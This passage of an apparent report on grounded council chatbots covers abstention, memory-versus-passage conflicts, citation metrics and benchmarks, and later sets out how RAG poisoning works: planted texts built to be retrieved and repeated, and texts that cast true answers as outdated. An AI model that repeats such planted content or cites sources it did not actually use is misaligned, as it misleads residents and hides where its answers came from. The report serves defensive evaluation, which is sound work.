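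Joren and colleagues advise against declining whenever the context is insufficient, because that would throw away correct answers. They trained a simple statistical model to decide when to decline, based on the sufficiency label and the answering model's estimate of its own confidence. Among the questions that were still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%. That is a good result for a general assistant, but most of the correct answers it would save for the council are off-policy because they come from the model's memory. The council should therefore be willing to decline more often than Joren and colleagues would.

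Adding passages also made the models decline less often overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. Thakur and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect. They wrote 300 questions about things added to Minecraft after the stored pages were collected, and tested 27 models on them, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, the models admitted not knowing the answer 17.1% of the time without passages and 56.4% of the time with five.

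These results can be reconciled because the studies counted different questions. Joren and colleagues counted all questions, including those the passages did answer, where declining less is an improvement. Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that the stored pages could not answer. For those questions, related passages that lacked the fact seem to have helped the models detect that it was missing. But 56.4% is still poor, probably because the models were also free to use their memory. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to use only the passages and to abstain if these held too little information. When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 3% of the questions.

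Some of the failures in the Minecraft test were false claims that something did not exist. One question asked how much protection copper horse armour gives. The game had added it after the cut-off, and the retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore give no protection. The true figure is 4 points. A council chatbot could likewise tell a resident that a new discount scheme does not exist because its page has not yet reached the index. The system prompt should tell the model that something may exist even if the passages do not mention it.

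Letting a chatbot search again when the first passages fall short can make it less likely to admit ignorance. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more searches, accuracy on answerable questions barely moved, from 68.5% to 69.3%, but the rate of admitting ignorance fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. In one case, a model that had correctly declined a question about an unfamiliar creature called the Sulfur Cube searched again, found a page about Magma Cubes, and answered from that. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, recommends repeated searching because one of its models declined too often. The model declined 74.9% of questions with five retrieved abstracts in the context, compared with 22.6% with none. Its developers considered this a fault because the model could have answered some of the questions from memory, but the council would consider it a success. GOV.UK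 Chat's planned "agentic loops" may also involve repeated searches, so its team should measure how often the chatbot declines correctly before and after the change.

Models also decline questions they could answer. Under the strict instruction, Llama 3.1 8B withheld 7% of the parts that Mohammadi's texts did cover. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, even the large model Qwen3-235B declined about 12% of questions for which it had enough information. Training models to abstain can make this worse. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model that other researchers had trained this way. It correctly declined 89.3% of the time, up from 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered.

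A partial answer is often the best compromise. When GOV.UK does not fully answer a question, GOV.UK Chat gives a "partial" answer and points to the most relevant guidance. The Government Digital Service considers this, or no answer at all, better than misleading information. If a resident asks how long they have to appeal a fine and whether appealing affects their credit rating, the council's chatbot can give the 28 days and state that the council's pages do not cover credit ratings. Mohammadi's results suggest that current models can do this when instructed to. The answer has to state clearly which part is missing, because a resident who asks two questions and gets one confident answer may assume it covers both.

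### Checking the finished answer

GOV.UK Chat's second guardrail is "another LLM", in DSIT's words, which checks the answer for unwanted advice and problems of language, tone and quality. DSIT does not list comparing each claim with the passages among these checks. The British team measures groundedness when it tests the system, but a calm, well-written answer with the wrong deadline could pass a check of tone and quality.

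A check that compares claims with passages, as the NIST chatbot's does, can still miss errors. Mohammadi had two models grade the same answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. One found unsupported additions in 2% of the parts that the text covered, and the other, a stronger model, found them in 17%. Most of the difference seems to come from overstated wording, which is what a final check is most needed to catch. DSIT's record names only one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for sorting questions, writing answers and evaluating them. A model that checks its own answers may misread a passage the same way twice.

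Suppose the council's model makes claims its passages don't support in 5% of answers, and the final check catches four out of five of these answers. One answer in a hundred would still reach a resident with an unsupported claim. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, that is 100 answers a month. The Government Digital Service writes that the guardrails on its own chatbot significantly reduce the risks but that "no LLM application is completely foolproof". DSIT adds that outside testers found this chatbot resilient overall but could not guarantee that every attempt to misuse it would fail.

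### When memory and passages disagree

Besides filling gaps in the retrieved passages, the model's memory can contradict a passage that contains an answer, and either the memory or the passage may be wrong.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured this on six models of the time. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, each with a document that contained the answer. They asked each model the question without the document, with it, and with versions that changed the answer by varying amounts. This let them separate cases where only the model's memory was right from cases where only the document was right.

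| Model | Repeats the document when only memory is right | Uses the document when only the document is right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

An operator wants a model with a low number in the middle column and a high one in the right column. Claude Opus and GPT-4o used correct documents almost equally often, but GPT-4o repeated false ones about twice as often, so some models are better than others at telling correct documents from false ones.

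Across the test, models were also less likely to adopt a document's value the further it was from their own answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine in a certain use, GPT-4o said 20 mg from memory, while the original document said 30 mg. When Wu and colleagues changed the document to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. A chatbot might therefore sometimes reject an absurd deadline, but it would probably accept 21 days in place of 28. In a separate comparison, adding four more passages reduced GPT-4o's rate of repeating false information from documents from 58% to 38%, though Claude Opus became less accurate when the document was correct.

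Those models are now outdated. In Jeripity Venkata's tests of newer ones, how well a model knew a fact made little difference to whether it followed the document when it was told to use only the document, but it mattered without that instruction. After GPT-5.5 had answered from memory, it accepted a contradicting sentence 94.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 71.0% of the time for famous ones. A council's appeal deadline is a very obscure fact, so a model should usually follow the retrieved passage over its memory.

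Facts that change may be an exception. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models most resisted the supplied text on facts that are disputed or change over time, and that these traits predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered more, but used mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. Government guidance is full of rates, ages and thresholds that change every year, and the old values may appear in thousands of pages of a model's training data. Operators should include recently changed figures in their tests.

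Operators should also repeat those tests whenever they change the model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. After the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the Qwen3 models answered from memory less often, by 12.7 percentage points on average, but one line of Mistral's models did so 20.9 points more often. In some models, rephrasing the question alone changed that rate by 80 points or more. These were mostly small models with no instruction about which source to trust, so a public chatbot with a strict prompt should be more consistent. But users will phrase the same question in different ways, so operators should test several phrasings of each.

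Any method that makes a model follow its passages more closely reduces the model's own errors but makes it repeat more of the errors in the passages. To reduce this problem, Wu and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted the two scales, and kept the more confident answer. Across cases with correct and false documents, GPT-4o's rate of wrongly following the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while its rate of wrongly ignoring the document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but only because half of the cases had a false document. A well-kept approved collection contains far fewer errors, so the same method could easily do more harm than good there.

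Setiawan found a similar trade-off. Researchers' software replaced the correct name or number in a passage with a plausible false one, then put that passage among four others that did not contain the answer. The instruction to abstain, which had worked well when the answer was missing, now often failed. The models answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. This makes sense because the instruction has the models judge whether the passages are sufficient, and by Joren and colleagues' definition they were. Setiawan then had the models answer again without passages and abstain if they were confident of a different answer. That cut the rate to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers.

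Such a check would be a poor way to block answers from the council's chatbot, because the model learned about appeal deadlines from other councils and would often disagree with a correct page. It could still be used to flag pages for review. The software would give the resident the answer from the page, record the disagreement, and let an officer look at the pages that cause the most disagreements. A strict instruction is still the right choice for a chatbot with an approved collection, but it makes the controls on that collection more important, because the model will seldom catch an error in it.

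### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot gave unlawful advice without anyone trying to trick it. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2023 to guide business owners. In 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, they found it advising landlords how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and telling business owners they could legally take a share of their workers' tips.

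City officials had known such things could happen. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a recorded panel discussion in which Kevin D. Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, brought up an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said. After the tests, the city left its chatbot online. Adams defended it and said improvements would make it the best chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business chatbot*.

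His successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and announced that month that he would end the chatbot. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that he called it "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported on 30 January that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000, and that the city had no date yet for taking it down. VICE later described it as discontinued.

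The published answers do not show which control failed. The search may have missed the page with the rule, or found a page about choosing tenants that did not mention vouchers. The model may also have answered from its training data. New York City forbids landlords to turn tenants away because they pay with vouchers, but many other parts of the United States allow it, so a model relying on text about the whole country could easily get this wrong. Reliance on training data is a less likely explanation for the answer about tips, because federal law also stops employers from keeping them. A misleading or incomplete passage seems a little more likely there, but only a record of what the search returned could settle it.

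## Measuring whether an answer is supported by its sources

An investigator who has the passages behind an answer can check each claim in the answer against them. Repeating this for a few hundred answers gives the operator a groundedness score for the whole chatbot, although the score depends a good deal on who or what judges the claims.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The usual procedure has five steps:

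1. Split the answer into claims, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others.
2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Match it to the passages that bear on it, out of those the model received.
4. Label it supported, contradicted or absent, depending on whether the passages confirm it, conflict with it or do neither.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

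A chatbot's answer may need rewording before it can be checked, because its meaning can depend on the conversation. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the example of a system that is asked how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and replies "he was 25 years old". A reader can't check that reply against a source until it names Harrison and the album. The source passage gives his birth date in February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968, but the reader has to calculate his age. A claim can therefore count as supported even if no passage contains its words.

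Suppose a resident asks the council's chatbot what they can do about a parking fine. Its invented reply makes five claims:

| Claim | Passage cited | What the retrieved passages contain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have 28 days to appeal. | Appeal a parking fine: time limit | The same limit | Supported |
| You can appeal online or by post. | None | The same two methods | Supported |
| You pay a lower rate if you pay within 14 days. | Pay a parking fine | The same offer | Supported |
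| The fine goes up if you do nothing. | Parking fines: what happens if you do nothing | The same increase | Supported |
| Appealing stops the 14-day clock. | Pay a parking fine | Nothing about this | Absent |

$$\text{groundedness}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}=\frac{4}{5}=80\%$$

A resident who believes the last claim may appeal, lose, and find that the lower rate is no longer available. The score doesn't account for this harm, and would still be 80% if the unsupported claim were about the colour of the appeal form. The score also depends on how the answer is split into claims. Counting "online" and "by post" separately raises it to five out of six, or 83%, so two scores are comparable only if the same method produced both.

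Because one unsupported claim can spoil an answer, operators should also measure the share of answers in which every claim is supported. That share falls as answers get longer. If 98% of claims are supported and errors are independent, only about 90% of five-claim answers are fully supported (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

Some evaluations save work by grading whole sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest in which research teams submit RAG systems and NIST provides human assessors. The assessors compare each sentence with the first passage it cites and give it 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for no support. A sentence that combined the 28-day limit with the stopped clock would get 0.5, and nobody could tell from the score which half was unsupported.

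### Citation precision and citation recall

Groundedness compares a claim with everything the model received, but the resident sees only the links. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two measures for the links themselves:

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims that their own citations fully support}}{\text{all claims about the world}}$$

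The council's answer has four citations, and three support their claims, so its precision is 75%. Three of its five claims have a supporting citation, so its recall is 60%. The claim about appealing online or by post is grounded, but it lowers recall because it has no link for the resident to check.

Operators need both measures because either is easy to raise alone. A chatbot that attached every council page to every sentence would have high recall but low precision. Another could reach 100% precision by citing one page for its safest claim and leaving the rest uncited. Liu and colleagues count two citations as correct when each page supports only part of a claim but together they support all of it.

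In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues tested four AI search engines on 1,450 queries and had people judge the results. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those figures are now out of date, but a more lasting finding is that the answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that engines which copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but included irrelevant material. Whatever the reason, operators can't rely on satisfaction ratings instead of checking sources.

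### People, entailment models and language models as judges

Rashkin and colleagues call their standard "Attributable to Identified Sources". A claim meets it if a reader would accept the claim with "According to this source" in front of it. Human raters first read the answer without the source and decide whether they understand it, because someone who can see the source may unconsciously fill in what a vague answer left out. They then read the source and judge whether it supports the answer.

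In trials on four sets of texts, pairs of trained raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time on whether a source supported an answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.69 and 0.79. The raters agreed less often with two of the researchers, who had discussed each case together. On conversational answers, the two groups agreed 78% of the time, and when they differed, the raters were usually more lenient. In one case, the answer named John Mayer as the founder of a charity, but the source gave the founder's name only as "mayer". The raters accepted the match and the researchers did not.

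Careful rating is slow. Even after gaining experience, raters needed an average of 73 seconds per conversational answer, and five people rated each answer. At that rate, 10,000 answers would take about 1,000 hours of raters' time.

An entailment model, which is a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another, costs much less, so an operator can run it on every answer. But it usually receives only one sentence and the passages cited for it, without the question or the rest of the answer. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", where the model cannot determine what "it" refers to.

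Xu and colleagues had people rate the citations in 1,000 answers from 1 to 5, then measured how closely automatic judges' scores correlated with those ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Automatic judge | Correlation on single statements | Correlation on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (T5-XXL), scoring citation recall | 0.41 | 0.22 |
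| GPT-4o, scoring citation recall | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, using Xu and colleagues' own method | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The comparison favours the bottom row because the raters followed guidelines that Xu and colleagues wrote, which also covered redundant citations and less credible sources. Comparing the top two rows is fairer, and the language model does better there too.

Language models still often disagree with people about whether a passage supports a sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the grades that GPT-4o and NIST's assessors gave to the same 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage from the 2024 contest. There were three possible grades, and the two matched on 56% of the pairs. If each had assigned its grades at random in the same proportions, they would have matched on about 34%, so the agreement is modest. GPT-4o was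 also more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. Its mistakes included treating police and security specialists as the same and overlooking the end of a sentence.

Some of the disagreements were due to mistakes by the assessors, though. Another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements without relying on either verdict, and agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original assessor in 31%. The assessors had sometimes missed a fact in the middle of a long passage. They had also approved some claims that the passage did not support, perhaps because they already believed them.

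In a second part of the study, assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some may have caught their own oversights, while others may have deferred to the model. An operator who wants an independent check should therefore hide the automatic grade until the reviewer has decided. Adding a second language model provides less independence than an operator might hope. On the disputed pairs, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the assessors.

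Automatic judges are better at comparing whole systems than at judging single answers. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the open model GPT-OSS 120B ranked the systems in the 2025 contest in much the same order as NIST's assessors did, but its scores on individual questions varied more from theirs. These errors partly cancel out over many questions, as long as they don't favor one system over another. The council could use such a judge to choose between two system prompts, but a person should read the passages when a resident complains about a particular answer.

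### What the FACTS benchmark measures

Operators choosing a model can start with public test results. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi et al., 2025), tests whether a model can write a long answer based on a document in its prompt. The first version had 1,719 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and finance, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of such tests. Three language models from different companies judged whether each response was eligible, meaning that it properly addressed the request, and whether the document supported it. Without the eligibility check, a model could score well with a short, safe answer that didn't help the user.

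Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, reported results in December 2025 from a second version with new judges. The same leaderboard includes a separate test of factual questions that models answer from memory. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Grounding in a supplied document | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
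| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Knowing a lot and keeping to a document are different abilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 26 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash when answering from memory, but 34 points lower when given a document. The grounding scores have a margin of error of two to three points either way. For a chatbot with an approved collection, the document score matters far more.

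Newer models did not always do better either. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 on grounding, and Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below its predecessor, even though it had more knowledge. All these models have since had successors, so the table is not a guide to choosing a model to buy in October 2026.

There are other reasons to read the scores carefully. They count whole responses, so 74.2% does not mean that a quarter of the claims lacked support. Gemini 2.0 Flash once led the first version with 83.6%, but the judges have changed since, so the lower scores don't show that models got worse. Google built the benchmark, and its own models took three of the top four places on grounding. The benchmark also gives the model the document, so it does not test whether a search finds the right passage.

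### How the British government evaluates GOV.UK Chat

An operator also has to test its chatbot on its own documents and its users' questions. The Government Digital Service scores GOV.UK Chat on groundedness, factual accuracy and four other criteria. The first, relevance and answer rate, covers whether the chatbot addresses the question and handles out-of-scope questions properly. Completeness means including all the necessary details, reliability means performing and answering consistently, and reputational safety covers the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate answers. The team aims for each change to improve at least one criterion without worsening any other, which guards against raising groundedness by refusing many questions.

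The evidence comes from three kinds of evaluation. Automatic tests compare the chatbot's output with reference data, partly using a language model as the judge. Specialists from the Government Digital Service and other departments read conversation logs. Software monitors live use and flags possible problems for people to review.

The operator reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90% during the pilots. Its account of the engineering work gives no separate score for groundedness and doesn't report how often the automatic judge agrees with the specialists. Nearly 70% of users found the prototype useful in 2023, but given Liu and colleagues' results, that is not evidence that its sources supported its answers.

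### Why most alarms can be false

When a detector flags live answers for review, many of the flags can be false alarms, because most of the answers are grounded. Suppose the council's chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 2%, or 200, are ungrounded. The council runs a detector with 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of ungrounded answers) and 95% specificity (it passes 95% of grounded ones). The detector would flag 160 ungrounded answers and 490 grounded ones, so about three-quarters of the answers sent for review would be grounded.

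| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Grounded answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{160}{160+490}\approx 25\%$$

Three in four flags are false alarms, even though the detector is right about most answers. Grounded answers outnumber ungrounded ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the grounded answers produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the ungrounded ones.

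The detector is still useful for choosing which answers to read. At 73 seconds each, one person could read the 650 flagged answers in about 13 hours and find 160 ungrounded ones, compared with about 13 ungrounded ones in 650 answers chosen at random. Automatically blocking every flagged answer is harder to justify, because it would stop 160 ungrounded answers but also deny 490 residents a grounded one.

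Improving specificity would increase the share of correct flags more than improving sensitivity would. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 98, and 62% of the flags would be correct. Even perfect sensitivity would bring that share to only 29% if specificity stayed at 95%.

A manager who looked only at the number of flags would also think the chatbot much worse than it is. The detector flags 6.5% of answers, but the true rate is 2%. With a known sensitivity and specificity, the council can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate:

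$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{0.065-0.05}{0.80-0.05}=2\%$$

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the specificity were 94%, the detector would flag about 7.5% of answers, and a council that still assumed 95% would calculate a true rate of 3.3%. The council should therefore measure the detector's error rates on a human-labelled sample of its own chatbot's answers instead of relying on a supplier's figures.

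### Where a claim comes from

A claim in an answer can come from the retrieved passages, the user's question, earlier sentences in the answer, or model memory. Xu and colleagues had people sort the statements in RAG answers into these four classes:

| Source | Share of statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 87.0% | The 28-day appeal limit, in the council's case |
| Earlier sentences | 9.3% | A calculation of the calories in an Oreo without its filling |
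| Model memory | 3.1% | The chemical formula of phenol, when the passages gave only its molar mass |
| User's question | 0.6% | An opening sentence that repeats what the user described |

A scorer that requires a citation for every statement will underrate answers containing statements that repeat the question or follow from earlier sentences, because these have no retrieved passage of their own to cite. For the council, the important class is statements drawn from the model's memory, because the council's rules require facts about its services to come from the retrieved passages. The 3.1% comes from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, answering general questions, so it is not an estimate for current public chatbots.

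It may also understate how much models take from memory. People assigned the classes by comparing texts, so a statement that appeared in a passage counted as coming from the passages even if the model would have written it anyway. In an experiment by Rashkin and colleagues, two small models received the question and the conversation but never the source document. The document still supported 25.2% of the understandable answers from one model and 21.8% from the other, so a check for support would have passed those answers.

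*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model also relied on that source in making the claim. For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the model would have written the same answer without the page. The paper calls this post-rationalisation.

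To look for it, they gave questions from real users to Command R+, a model built for RAG, together with five Wikipedia passages each. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents that gave them no factual context. Then they ran the questions again. Where the model repeated its earlier statement, they checked whether it now cited the altered document:

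| Document with the added phrase | Cited for that phrase |
|---|---|
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |
| A random document | 12% |

The model shouldn't cite a bare phrase, so these results suggest that it often looked for matching words after it had settled on an answer. It cited the planted decoy up to 57% of the time, which Wallat and colleagues summarise as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower. They tested one model on one set of questions, and the test is valid only if adding the phrase did not change how the model arrived at its answer.

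The council would see the difference when a page changes. A model that had been writing "28 days" from memory, with a link to the correct page, might keep doing so after the council cut the limit to 21 days. Before the change, its answers would have scored perfectly. To find out which text an answer depends on, an investigator has to change or remove passages and run the question again.

### A planted document can score perfectly

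All these measures compare an answer with its sources without checking the sources themselves. Rashkin and colleagues exclude source quality from their standard. Even GOV.UK Chat's factual accuracy criterion checks facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeated an error on an official page could pass.

Suppose residents have 28 days to appeal, but an attacker plants a page in the council's collection that says they have 7. The chatbot retrieves the page, answers "You have 7 days to appeal", and links to it. The answer scores 100% on groundedness, citation precision and citation recall, and an accurate detector of unsupported claims would not flag it. If the search returned only the planted page and the model wrote the correct "28 days" from memory, that answer would score zero. To catch the false deadline, the council needs to check answers against something the attacker cannot edit, such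 as a list of important questions with answers that an officer has verified and stored outside the collection.

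## False documents among the sources

A planted page that gives residents a false 7-day deadline to appeal does harm only if the search retrieves it and the model repeats it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed to make both happen. With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time in collections of millions of passages.

### Two conditions for a planted document

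Zou and colleagues' *retrieval condition* requires the search to rank the planted text among the top k passages for the target question, the one whose answer the attacker wants to change. Their *generation condition* requires the model to give the attacker's answer when the planted text is the only passage it receives. They reason that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside other passages.

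The conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated a resident's question would rank very high, but it would contain no deadline for the model to repeat. A convincing article about shorter deadlines might rank below the council's own pages. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. One part stays close to the wording of the question so that the search retrieves the text. The other is a false account of about 30 words, written by GPT-4. They then asked a model the question with only that account in its context, and if the model did not give the false answer, GPT-4 wrote another. On average this took between one and three attempts, depending on the test set.

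They also tried each part without the other. These results are for Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search part only | 100% | 3% |
| False account only | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

Nobody had adapted the texts in the middle row to the search, yet they changed more than two-thirds of the answers, and every answer on another test set, HotpotQA. An ordinary false article on the right subject can therefore corrupt a chatbot's answers even if its author knows nothing about how chatbots search.

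### Why five texts matter when k is 5

In these tests the attacker could add texts but could not read the collection or query the chatbot's model. In the harder version, called "black-box", the attacker had no access to the embedding model either. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three test sets and picked a wrong answer for each question. They then added five texts per question to collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million genuine passages. Across eight language models, the black-box attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time.

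Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest collection. A large collection offers little protection, because a planted text competes only with the few genuine passages closest to the question. When Zou and colleagues repeated the test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, the success rate was still between 94% and 100%.

The number of planted texts matters more. Like the council's chatbot, the one in these tests retrieved five passages. The 96% in the table means that an average of 4.8 of those five were planted, so the model usually saw no genuine passage. In the council's search, the best genuine passage scored 0.86 and the fifth, an irrelevant one about parking permits, scored 0.61. One planted passage scoring 0.87 would push out only the fifth. Five of them would push out every genuine passage, including the one with the 28-day limit, and the model would see nothing that contradicted them.

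Zou and colleagues confirmed this by varying both numbers. The attack succeeded less often when the chatbot retrieved more than five passages or the attacker planted fewer than five texts, because genuine passages then entered the context.

The reported success rates slightly overstate how well the attack worked. Software counted a success whenever the false answer appeared in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When people checked the answers, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Even before the attack, the chatbot answered only 70% to 83% of questions correctly.

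More elaborate designs helped somewhat. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the retrieved passages before relying on them, still gave the false answer 73% to 87% of the time. An agent that could search repeatedly gave it 52% to 72% of the time. The agent's results suggest that repeated searching makes poisoning harder but does not prevent it, which is relevant to GOV.UK Chat's planned "agentic loops".

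### One text can be enough

Planting five texts for every question takes work, and five new pages about parking appeals might attract attention. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to one text per question, with k still at 5. With one text, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and test set. The paper's own attack succeeded 84% to 98% of the time.

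The false text works by mentioning the correct answer but presenting it as outdated and the false one as current. This can lead the model to disregard the genuine passages beside it. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as more natural prose. The attacker has to know the correct answer first, but for public guidance they can read it on the official page.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30, this attack's success rate stayed about the same. Extra passages can outweigh a text that simply states a falsehood, but they do not help much if the model treats all the other passages as out of date.

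This is awkward for official guidance, because genuine pages also contain notices that older rules no longer apply. If the council shortens its appeal period, the chatbot should follow the new page. Training a model to distrust such notices would therefore cause other errors. It would be safer for the software to take dates and legal status from the record kept for each page, and to tell the model to ignore any claims in a passage about whether it is current. A planted page without an approved start date would then not count as a replacement for the old one.

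### Official collections and current models

All these success rates assume that the attacker has already placed the text in the collection. The chance that a whole attack works has three parts:

$$P(\text{attack works})=P(\text{text gets in})\times P(\text{search retrieves it})\times P(\text{model repeats it})$$

The second and third probabilities are each conditional on the previous step succeeding, and the experiments measure only the two combined. The first probability may be close to 1 on a public wiki. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The first probability should be very small in a council's collection with two named editors and a separate approver, so controls on editing matter more than any defence applied after the search.

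Once an attacker is inside, though, a closed collection can be easier to poison than Wikipedia. Well-organised guidance gives each fact once, so only one of the council's passages could contradict a false deadline. An attacker with an editor's password can change "28" to "7" on the real page instead of adding a competing one. That page already ranks first, and after the edit no correct passage remains to contradict it.

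Some features of a real service would make the attack harder. GOV.UK Chat weights its ranking by document type and splits pages at their headings, so a text designed to match one question might rank poorly or be split in two. Differences in how users word a question are less of an obstacle. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the target questions, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%.

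The models in both studies are old. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4, PaLM 2 and several smaller models, and the newest models in Zhang and colleagues' main tests were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Jeripity Venkata's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 suggests that current models would still meet the generation condition, since both nearly always repeated a lone false sentence. So an attack that fills the whole context with planted passages would probably still work.

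The one-text results are a weaker guide to current models, because they depend on how a model weighs one false passage against several genuine ones. Telling the model to abstain when the passages are insufficient may also lower the rate. In Setiawan's test, small models given such an instruction still answered about 26% of the questions with the planted error. The altered passage in that test did not try to discredit the others, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

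### When anyone can publish a source

Anyone who owns a website has a chance to supply text to a chatbot that searches the open web. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested this in 2026 and described the result to Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. On his little-visited website, he published a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He based it on an invented contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it.

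Germain also invented a list of traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched for it during the interview, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, described two of the made-up officers.

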